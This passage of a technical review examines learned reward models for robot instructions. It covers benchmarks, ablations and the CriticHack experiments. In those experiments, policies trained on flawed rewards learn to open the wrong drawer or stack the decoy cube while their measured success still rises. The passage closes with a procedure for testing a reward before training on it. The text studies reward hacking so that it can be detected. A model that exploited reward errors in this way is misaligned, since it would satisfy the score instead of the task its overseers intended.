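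Liang and colleagues criticised earlier tests for reusing robots, camera angles or scenes from the training data. Their test set, RBM-EVAL-OOD, contains new recordings from three institutions, and none of the compared models had trained on these recordings. According to the main text, the set has 976 videos with six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six are absent from Robometer's training data. But in an appendix table, the total is 571 videos from five kinds of robot.

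| Model | Reward training data | Value order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | None | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward-8B | RoboReward | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward-4B | RoboReward | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | RoboReward | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | Its full dataset | 0.94 | 0.64 |

RoboReward-4B and Robometer start from the same base model, so we can partly separate the effects of method and data in the table. With the same data, Robometer's method raised tau from 0.50 to 0.55, though some of that gain may come from fewer ties. The larger dataset raised tau to 0.64.

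The 0.64 is an average over six subsets, each weighted equally. One subset, from a small single-arm robot, covers only four tasks, and Robometer scored 0.87 there. Another, from a pair of Koch arms, covers 20 tasks, and Robometer scored 0.48. Weighting each task equally might well give a lower average. On the Koch arms, the version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data did slightly better, at 0.53, so more data did not help on every subset.

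The appendices name tasks such as folding a towel, stirring beans in a pot and unzipping a pencil case, but don't specify which instructions, or how many, are missing from Robometer's training data. Some of the tasks almost certainly resemble ones in the training data, which includes a dataset with folding tasks and another with instructions such as "stir 3 times". The result is good evidence that Robometer works on new recordings, and some evidence that it works on new robots. It doesn't show how much accuracy drops when the instruction is new.

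The two-by-two design would also separate the causes here if it used familiar and new robots and rooms instead of familiar and new responses. The existing videos might already be enough for half of this design. Researchers could sort the tasks by whether the same goal appears in training under any wording, then compare the two groups within each robot and room.

### When success depends on a detail

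D&A-Bench, from Memmel and colleagues, is much smaller but tests the details of instructions more closely. It has 54 videos of a two-armed robot attempting 14 tasks, with ten wordings of each instruction. Half of the videos show successful attempts. One task is to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee, and in one failure the robot stops at 14.8 grams. Other tasks are to press the enter key and to unplug only the white cable. Many failures are near misses, so it is harder for a reward model to reach a high tau without using the instruction.

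Describe-and-Assess scored 0.67 with Gemini 3 Flash as its general model, Robometer 0.56 and RoboReward 0.43. Gemini 3 Flash with a single plain prompt scored about 0.44, slightly above RoboReward. Much of the benefit on this benchmark therefore comes from the general model, but separating description from assessment added about 0.23.

Fourteen tasks are too few to rank the best systems with confidence. If tau varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each average would be

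0.5 / √14 ≈ 0.13,

slightly more than the gap between Describe-and-Assess and Robometer. All the systems judged the same tasks, so a comparison task by task could be more precise. The ten wordings help to test paraphrases, but they don't turn 14 goals into 140.

### Results with newer general models

Describe-and-Assess can use a new general model without any retraining. Memmel and colleagues tried it with 28 models and found that stronger ones usually gave better rankings. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it beat the trained reward models on all three benchmarks:

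| Benchmark and measure | Describe-and-Assess with GPT-6 Astra | Best trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| D&A-Bench, tau (higher is better) | 0.790 | 0.56 (Robometer) |
| RBM-EVAL-OOD, tau (higher is better) | 0.714 | 0.648 (Robometer) |
| RoboRewardBench, error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.665 (RoboReward-8B) |

On RoboRewardBench, GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting also reached 0.63, so the three-step method may not be necessary there.

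Google's Gemini 4 Argon did even better on RBM-EVAL-OOD, with a tau of 0.734, but a plain prompt worked about as well as Describe-and-Assess. On D&A-Bench, Describe-and-Assess still improved the model's results significantly. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained Gemini 4 Argon on RBM-EVAL-OOD, partly because the company advertises the model for estimating robots' progress. They have no direct evidence, and the model may need less help with those videos.

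These results favour using a strong general model as a reward model today, if its cost and delay are acceptable. Describe-and-Assess took 24 to 58 seconds and cost 1.5 to 6 cents per video with the Gemini models for which Memmel and colleagues report costs. But the results don't show that robot reward training is ineffective, because Robometer has only 4 billion parameters. A fair baseline for judging its training is the same Qwen3-VL model without that training.

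### Where the transfer comes from

Liang and colleagues removed parts of Robometer's training to find out which ones matter. In one set of experiments, they trained on simulated tasks from four parts of the LIBERO benchmark and tested on a fifth, LIBERO-90, which has the same simulated arm but different tasks. In the other set, they trained on either the full dataset or only its successful videos, and tested on RBM-EVAL-OOD.

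| Version | Tau on LIBERO-90 | Tau on RBM-EVAL-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Smaller network without the pretrained vision-language model | −0.14 | 0.01 |

Comparisons helped even when all the original videos were successes, because wrong-task pairs and reversed videos provided negative examples. The version with only progress labels had a value order correlation of 0.96 on LIBERO-90 and 0.93 on RBM-EVAL-OOD, so most of the improvement would not have shown up in value order correlation.

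The rise to 0.92 on LIBERO-90 may be partly because the model learned that shaky movement means failure. Liang and colleagues made failures for both the training and test suites by adding random noise to the movements of successful demonstrations. This shortcut can't explain the gain on RBM-EVAL-OOD, where people collected the failures on real robots.

The last row suggests that transfer depends heavily on pretraining, but the two models also differ in size and design. The smaller network has about 500 million parameters, an eighth as many as Robometer. It does use pretrained encoders for images and for text, but it lacks a large model that has already learned to connect the two. That part of pretraining may be crucial for a reward model that must match words to a scene.

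Liang and colleagues removed one kind of training data at a time to measure its effect. Tau on RBM-EVAL-OOD fell from 0.643 to 0.560 without wrong-task pairs, to 0.585 without pairs of better and worse attempts, and to 0.480 without reversed videos. The drop to 0.560 probably understates the value of wrong-task pairs, because they are meant to make the score change with the instruction, which tau doesn't measure.

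RoboReward's results also depend on negative examples. Removing the shortened videos from the training data raised the 4-billion-parameter model's error on RoboRewardBench from 0.845 to 1.075. Removing the rewritten instructions as well raised it to 1.450, above the base model's 1.032 before reward training. The model's error on the attempts graded by people hardly changed, at 0.797. Those attempts include real failures, but they all come from one type of robot, and what the model learned from them did not generalise to the rest of the benchmark. The effect may differ in size elsewhere, since the same procedure produced the negative examples for both training and testing.

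Describe-and-Assess performs worse if the task is simply hidden from the describer. On RBM-EVAL-OOD with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a plain prompt had a tau of 0.486. Hiding the task lowered it to 0.343, because the descriptions left out important objects or named them ambiguously. Adding the list of objects raised it to 0.546, and stating what success would look like raised it to 0.626. The method therefore works only if the describer gets some information from the instruction.

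Fine-tuning Robometer on the RoboFAC dataset raised its tau from 0.44 to 0.80. Using 0.80 as a rough ceiling, the original model achieved about 54% of what it could reach with suitable training. The plain Qwen3-VL model would have given a misleading ceiling, since it reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

### Tests with the wrong instruction

The most relevant evidence comes from tests that include a video of a different task from the one instructed. Liang and colleagues gave Robometer an instruction and two videos from the same subset of RBM-EVAL-OOD, only one of which showed the instructed task. Robometer chose correctly 97.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model that doesn't use the instruction. An earlier method that prompts GPT-5 mini to compare the final frames got 65.1%. When both videos showed the instructed task but differed in quality, Robometer's accuracy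 was 82.5%.

These figures show that Robometer does not ignore instructions, but most of the wrong videos are probably easy to reject. One subset has 24 videos of four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a plate on the sink. A rule that uses only the task category could distinguish many such tasks. The subset's 500 comparisons must also reuse the same few videos many times.

Both teams also paired each instruction with each video in a matrix and measured the share of reward that went to matching pairs. Of the models that Liang and colleagues compared, Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs most clearly. In Memmel and colleagues' matrices, Describe-and-Assess consistently gave mismatched pairs zero progress. The trained models also separated the pairs, but the other zero-shot methods often rewarded the wrong task. Liang and colleagues chose their tasks at random, so their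 matrix may also contain few mismatched pairs that are close to matching.

*ARS* (2026) proposes a measure for progress scores called the correct-mismatch progress gap. It is the final score under the correct instruction minus the highest score at any point under a wrong one. If a model's score rises smoothly from 0 to 1 under the correct instruction but stays at 0.99 under an unrelated one, its value order correlation is perfect but its gap is only 0.01. Using the highest score also catches a model whose score rises briefly under the wrong instruction and then falls.

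Testing whether a reward model understands instructions requires its scores for both correct and unrelated instructions. *ProgressCompass* (2026) reports that a reward model called VLAC correctly gave a score of 0 to videos paired with unrelated instructions. But when the instruction was correct, VLAC's final score was −63.8 on a scale where 100 means completion, so its zeros don't show that it understood the instructions.

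*ProgressCompass* also tests instructions that nearly match the video. In one group, the video stops before the robot has carried out the whole instruction, although every action so far is correct. Robometer's progress estimates were wrong by 32.7 points on average, TOPReward's by 50.3 and the ProgressCompass model's by 7.3. In another group, the researchers deleted steps from the instruction, so the video showed more than the instruction required and the final score should have been 100. The ProgressCompass model was wrong by 15.8 points and the others by 24.0 to 40.2. The whole test has only 15 negative examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the large errors suggest that reward models often score whether the scene looks finished without accounting for how much the instruction required.

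*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) introduced a larger test of this kind, RRM-Bench-1K, in November. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies on a real robot. In one, a robot sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain it was supposed to wipe off. A score that tracks movement, elapsed time or similarity to successful videos would still rise. The benchmark also pairs the same video with a narrower task, which makes it a close swap test. In the paper's comparison, no other test set fully provides such variants.

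### Robots trained with these rewards

The developers also used the reward models to train real robots. In the experiments below, reinforcement learning adjusted the random input to an existing policy without changing the policy. This method works best when the robot can already perform the right movements but chooses them too rarely.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
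| Put the bowl on the table | 20% | 85% (Robometer) | 55% (RoboReward-4B) |
| Put the corn in the pot, then put on the lid | 20% | 70% (Robometer) | 20% (RoboReward-4B) |
| Put the fruit in the bowl | 10% | 100% (Describe-and-Assess) | 5% (TOPReward) |
| Move the toy monkey onto the towel | 5% | 50% (RoboReward-8B) | 75% (human reward) |
| Pull the drawer out | 10% | 80% (RoboReward-8B) | 90% (human reward) |

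The fruit task is a good test of whether the reward depends on the instruction. The original policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone when it should have picked up a banana. Describe-and-Assess gave the cone no reward, but TOPReward rewarded both objects. The policy trained on TOPReward's scores never improved.

RoboReward made a similar mistake in the bowl task. It often gave the top grade when the robot moved another object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the error. During training it recorded 45 false successes and 6 true ones, while Robometer recorded 18 true successes and no false ones. Robometer may still record false successes on other tasks, since *CriticHack* found that policies trained on its scores handled the wrong object more often.

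Reward models can also help robots learn from recordings that mix good and bad attempts. In two such tasks, Robometer's rewards led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative on average. Memmel and colleagues used recordings of a robot moving a red book from a shelf to a grey box. When the robot imitated the successful attempts, including the clumsier ones, it succeeded 20% of the time. Using rewards from Describe-and-Assess raised this to 100%. On another book task, imitation was already competitive, and the rewards mainly improved speed, cutting the average time of a successful attempt from 29 seconds to 19.

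The evidence that better reward scores lead to better policies comes mostly from familiar tasks. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it, but the reward models had been trained on those same tasks. Liang and colleagues tested two new tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, using reward models trained on other parts of LIBERO. Policies learned faster with Robometer's full training method than with reduced versions of it, and two to four times faster than with a reward for success alone.

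The real-robot results are also imprecise. The Robometer and RoboReward figures come from 20 trials each, so the difference between 85% and 55% has a standard error of about 14 points. More importantly, each experiment tests one or two instructions. It shows that a reward was good enough for those tasks on that robot in that room, but we would need to test many more instructions to estimate how often a reward is good enough.

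## Train a policy on the reward for a new instruction

Reward models are usually tested on outcomes collected in advance. A policy in training produces its own outcomes and learns to produce more of those that score highest. If the reward model overrates some rare outcome, the policy may find it and repeat it. Training a policy on a held-out instruction and counting real successes is therefore the most realistic test of a reward model, but the result is hard to interpret because a policy can fail simply because it never finds the right behaviour.

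### How selection magnifies rare errors

Suppose a robot attempts the toy-language instruction "put the red cube on the shelf". It succeeds in 10% of attempts, and in another 5% it puts the cube on the tray. The reward model scores these near misses slightly above the successes, and scores both well above everything else. It still ranks a random success above a random failure 85/90 ≈ 94% of the time, because few of the failures are near misses.

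If the reward model chooses the best of n attempts, it picks a near miss whenever there is one, with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It picks a success if there is at least one success and no near miss, with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.85ⁿ.

| Attempts to choose from | Success | Near miss | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| 16 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

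Choosing from four attempts nearly triples the success rate, but choosing from 64 leaves it lower than with no selection. Training a policy can have the same effect. A little training makes both successes and near misses more common, but near misses can replace successes if training continues for long.

Underrating successes weakens the learning signal, as Lee and colleagues point out. In their tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 both overrated failures and underrated successes. It gave full marks to a failed attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot pulled the drawer open as instructed.

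### What a policy's success rate can hide

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes two ways to misjudge a reward from the policy trained on it. A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the learning algorithm fails to maximise it. A false positive occurs when the reward is wrong but the policy still behaves correctly. For example, if a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy will still go to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the policy goes to C instead of B.

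Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *ReWiND* that a correct reward can still fail to train a policy. They trained a progress model and a policy on 20 simulated tasks, then continued training the policy on eight new ones. When the only reward was a true signal of success, the policy's success rate stayed near zero, because it seldom succeeded and so had almost nothing to learn from. Adding the learned progress score raised the success rate to 79%. A policy trained with an earlier learned reward reached about 40% under the same conditions.

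The policy also received the true success bonus, so the 79% does not show that the progress model alone could have taught these tasks. The researchers also chose the eight tasks because the policy's initial behaviour on them was reasonable. On real robots, they found that the method did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task.

A policy can learn slowly even from a reward that ranks every outcome correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this for language models when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write. The training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that trains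 one policy quickly may train another slowly.

Training the reward model and the policy together, as AGILE did, is another source of confusion, because the reward model then only has to correct the mistakes that this policy makes during training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested such rewards by freezing them and training a new policy from scratch, whereas AGILE's own frozen-reward experiment continued with the old policy. In a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training between rounds of data collection improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that the data then contained too few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy makes at first.

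They also used a small world of two rooms, where the policy should stay in the inner room. In a world this simple, they could compute the best policy for a given reward exactly, so poor exploration could not have caused any failure. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, some with a true reward near zero. The original policy had rarely visited the outer room, and the reward network wrongly gave high scores to places there. Averaging five reward networks reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The task stayed the same throughout these experiments, so a new instruction could only add to the problem.

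### Separate reward errors from poor exploration

In 2019, Fu and colleagues ran an early experiment that separates the two causes. They used 1,413 tasks in simulated houses, with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed". They trained the reward model on 1,004 of the tasks. Another 236 used new combinations of objects and locations in the same houses, and the remaining 173 were in new houses.

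The reward model learned from ten demonstrations per task by inverse reinforcement learning. At each training step, a program computed the best policy for the current reward. Training then raised the reward for actions that were more common in the demonstrations than under this policy, and lowered it for actions that were less common. Computing the best policy required a complete map of each training house, but the finished reward model needed only the command, the camera images and the robot's action.

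Fu and colleagues tested rewards by turning them into behaviour in two ways. An exact planner, which had the map, computed the best possible policy for a given reward. DQN, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, had to find rewards by trial and error. As a control, they trained the same kind of network directly on the correct reward values, which would be unavailable in practice.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New houses |
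|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, exact planner | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Control reward, exact planner | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Learned reward, DQN | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Control reward, DQN | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Learned reward, DQN with hints | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Control reward, DQN with hints | 54.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| Policy that copies the best actions, no reward | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |

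The planner always finds the behaviour with the highest learned reward, so its failures come from the reward model or from ambiguous commands (one house had two beds). The learned reward therefore led to the wrong behaviour in about half of the new tasks. Its success rate fell by 15 points between the training tasks and the new ones, while the control's fell by 12. Most of the 15-point drop would probably remain even with perfect training labels.

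With DQN, both rewards gave about 8%, so the control's much better reward made no difference. The main obstacle was exploration, because a robot that moves at random almost never completes one of these tasks. A researcher who had tried only DQN might have wrongly concluded that the learned reward was useless.

The rows with hints complicate this explanation. Fu and colleagues added a term to the reward for each step from state s to state s′:

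γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is how much reward the best policy could still collect from that state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The term gives immediate credit for getting closer to the goal. Over a long episode the terms almost cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting point, so they don't change which policy is best. With hints, the control reward recovered to between 55% and 59%, but the learned reward reached only 13% to 15%. Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation for that gap.

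Fu and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were noisy. For example, a reward model might correctly give 10 for reaching the goal but wrongly give 0.2 for each step spent in a doorway. A robot with 30 steps can collect at most 6 in the doorway, so a planner would send it to the goal. A policy that has never reached the goal has only the doorway reward to learn from, and may learn to stay there. Planning therefore tests whether the highest-scoring behaviour is right, while ordinary training also tests whether the rewards along the way lead the policy to that behaviour.

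The comparison with copying is uneven because the planner had a map of the new house and the policy trained by copying did not. The result supports learning a reward where planning or further training is possible, but it doesn't show that a reward model generalises to new commands better than a policy does.

The test of new commands was also fairly mild. The 697 navigation tasks could name only 14 objects and a limited number of rooms, so most of the navigation commands had probably appeared in training for another house. Yet with the planner, success on new tasks fell more for navigation (from 69.7% to 47.8%) than for moving objects (from 63.8% to 56.7%), so much of the loss may have had little to do with new wording.

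### Train on generated instructions

Fu and colleagues built their commands from templates. Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used instructions, averaging 29 words, that people had written for routes through 90 real buildings. Many of these instructions describe the route as well as the destination, so they don't specify only a goal.

Zhou and Small trained a generator that writes an instruction for a given route, to cover more instructions than people had written. They used it to add instructions to the expert demonstrations, to describe the policy's own attempts as extra positive examples for the reward model, and to give the policy more instructions to practise. With the generator, success on new routes rose from 44.9% to 53.0% in buildings from the training data. In new buildings it rose from 30.8% to 35.7%, and to 49.1% after further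 practice there on generated instructions. Without the generator, the learned reward was hardly better than copying the demonstrations, which gave 44.5% in the training buildings and 30.0% in new ones.

Using only some of these additions could lower the success rate. When generated instructions appeared only in the reward model's positive examples, success fell to 42.7%, because the reward model had learned to recognise generated text and gave it a high score whatever the policy did. Adding them to the negative examples too raised success to 50.4%. When the policy practised on generated instructions that appeared only in the reward model's negative examples, success fell to 39.9%. Zhou and Small conclude that the reward did not generalise well to these instructions, but the reward model may also have learned to give generated text a low score.

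Zhou and Small measured only the policy's success and didn't run a planner or a policy trained on the true reward. More varied instructions helped the whole system in their experiment, but we can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from the reward model.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

*CriticHack*, the source of the drawer experiment mentioned earlier, is the most detailed recent test of this kind. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. If it fails to do so and opens the upper drawer, which is already partly open, more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure, a near miss for the instruction. The simulator records how far each drawer moved, but the reward models have no access to this record.

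The policy first learned from demonstrations, then trained on 5,040 attempts per run, with a score at the end of each attempt as its reward. In the main experiment, this score was Robometer's estimated probability of success, based on eight images. Other runs used RoboReward-8B's grade or Robometer's published training recipe, which combines progress scores with a success detector. As a control, some runs used the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward. The researchers tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. Before training on rewards, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

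| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All four rewards appear to work if we measure only success. With the control, the policy learned the task without opening the wrong drawer more often, so neither exploration nor the learning algorithm explains the difference. With three more runs each, Robometer still produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% range of about 5 to 12.

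The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before reward training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true opening. Success rose from 10.8% before reward training to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true opening.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

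Robometer also passed a standard accuracy test on the initial policy's attempts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. Robometer reached 0.850. But of the 424 failures, only 72 involved the wrong drawer, and most of the others had made little progress. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against those other failures and 0.539 against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is their weighted average:

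(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

So the easy failures hid a near-complete inability to tell the two drawers apart.

The same scores explain why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the initial policy. The best policy is then the initial policy with the probability of each attempt multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if and only if its average score is above the average for all attempts.

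Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a rough illustration, if β = 0.5 and every attempt of one kind has that kind's average score, the multipliers are 3.60 for successes, 3.39 for wrong-object failures and 1.43 for other failures. After rescaling, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than opening the right one, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it replaces.

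Selecting more strongly for a learned reward can reduce success, as in the toy example. In a restricted version of the experiment, the trained selector could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In one run, training the selector on Robometer's score raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and reduced successes from 12 to 4. Training it on the true reward produced 54 successes.

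A second task shows how a wrong reward can produce the right behaviour. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. When the decoy was in that position, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes were swapped, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to more than 80%, so testing only this arrangement would have hidden the error in the reward.

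### The drawer result is a category-only rule

The researchers ran a swap test on 3,584 drawer attempts, 512 from each of seven policies, to find out whether the scores depended on which drawer the instruction named. They kept the images fixed and changed the instruction. The table gives Robometer's average scores.

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
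| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The unrelated instruction in the last row reduced the scores almost to zero, so the score does depend on the instruction. But the other three rows show that Robometer hardly used the name of the drawer. Under the correct instruction, a success outscored a wrong-drawer attempt only 58.3% of the time (an AUROC of 0.583). Naming the top drawer should have reversed the order, but it widened the gap in favour of the middle drawer. Naming the bottom drawer made both outcomes wrong, yet both scores rose.

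This is the pattern to expect from a category-only rule. Robometer's score depends on whether the instruction is about opening a drawer, but not in the right way on which drawer it names. Its slight preference for the middle drawer appears under all three drawer instructions, so it must come from something in the images. The double difference from the earlier swap tests gives the same verdict:

(0.679 − 0.619) − (0.747 − 0.602) = −0.085.

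A reward model that used the drawer's name correctly would have a clearly positive value.

Some of the wrong-drawer attempts moved the upper drawer only a little over 20 mm, so they may not have deserved a full score for "open the top drawer". That can't explain why attempts that opened the middle drawer scored higher under the new instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. For the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

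The instruction stays the same during policy training, so a rule that checks only the object's category rewards the policy for opening any drawer. *CriticHack* does not establish whether "open the middle drawer" was new to either reward model, so its results don't measure a drop in performance caused by new instructions. But a reward model with this error can't be relied on for a new instruction that differs only in the object it names.

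### Predict the problem, then repair the reward

The explanation depends only on the initial policy's attempts, so researchers can test for the problem before training. They can label and score those attempts, then check whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. On the drawer task, the comparison is with all attempts. On the stacking task, it is with successful stacks, because the policy mainly chooses which cube to stack. *CriticHack* reports that the test gave the right answer in all nine studies that used it, and that seven of the predictions were made before training. All nine studies used the same two tasks, so the test's reliability on other tasks is uncertain.

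Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the correct instruction made the problem worse, because naming the top drawer had raised the scores for the middle drawer. After subtraction, a success outscored a wrong-object failure only 19% of the time.

A better repair was to change the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, a program returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position and rendered the images again. Opening the wrong drawer then received a low score, because the new images showed that drawer in its original position. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward.

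This repair needs no labelled attempts, but it does need a simulator and a program that identifies the objects named in a new instruction. The reward model failed at this part of the interpretation. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the policy had nudged another drawer more than 1 mm, so the rule would have given them no reward.

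### A procedure for a new instruction

These experiments suggest starting with cheap tests of the reward and training a policy only afterwards.

1. **Set up an independent success check.** In a simulator, a program can read the positions of the objects. On a real robot, people can watch the videos without seeing the scores. The check should count near misses separately from other failures. The reward model's own success detector is no substitute, since Robometer's fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes in one set of drawer attempts.

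2. **Label and score the initial policy's attempts.** *CriticHack* used between 120 and 512. Compare the average score of near misses with the averages for successes and for all attempts. If successes or near misses are missing, stage some, because the reward model's treatment of them is otherwise unknown. Check the spread of the scores too, since nearly equal scores can make training very slow.

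3. **Search for high scores without training.** Use an exact planner if the world is simple enough. Otherwise, draw groups of n attempts from those already scored, pick the highest-scoring one in each group, and plot true success and near misses as n grows. The labelled attempts from the previous step are enough for this. In one collection of 20,992 drawer attempts, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures, although its overall AUROC was 0.813.

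4. **Train new policies on the frozen reward, and others on the true one.** Use the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts for both rewards, with several runs of each. Apply the success check at regular intervals, because near misses may overtake successes late in training.

The combination of results then points to a likely cause:

| Search with the learned reward | Training on the true reward | Training on the learned reward | Likely explanation |
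|---|---|---|---|
| Finds successes | Fails | Fails | Poor exploration or an unsuitable learning algorithm |
| Finds successes | Succeeds | Fails | Noisy or nearly equal scores, or errors on outcomes that appear only during training |
| Finds near misses | Succeeds | Produces near misses | The reward model overrates the near misses |
| Finds successes | Fails | Succeeds | The learned reward gives useful partial credit |
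| Finds successes | Succeeds | Succeeds, with few near misses | The reward is good enough for this instruction, scene and policy |

Best-of-n selection is weaker than a planner because it can only find outcomes that the initial policy already produces. A good result doesn't rule out errors on behaviour that emerges later in training. The same procedure works for a chatbot: sample responses as the attempts, and have a program or people check whether they meet the request.

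Each pass through these steps tests one instruction. Labelling 200 attempts for each of 20 held-out instructions requires 4,000 attempts, fewer than one *CriticHack* training run. It makes sense to run the search on all 20 but train policies only for a random few, plus any whose near misses score suspiciously high. Each instruction also needs more than one arrangement of the objects, with the named object and the object most easily mistaken for it swapped.
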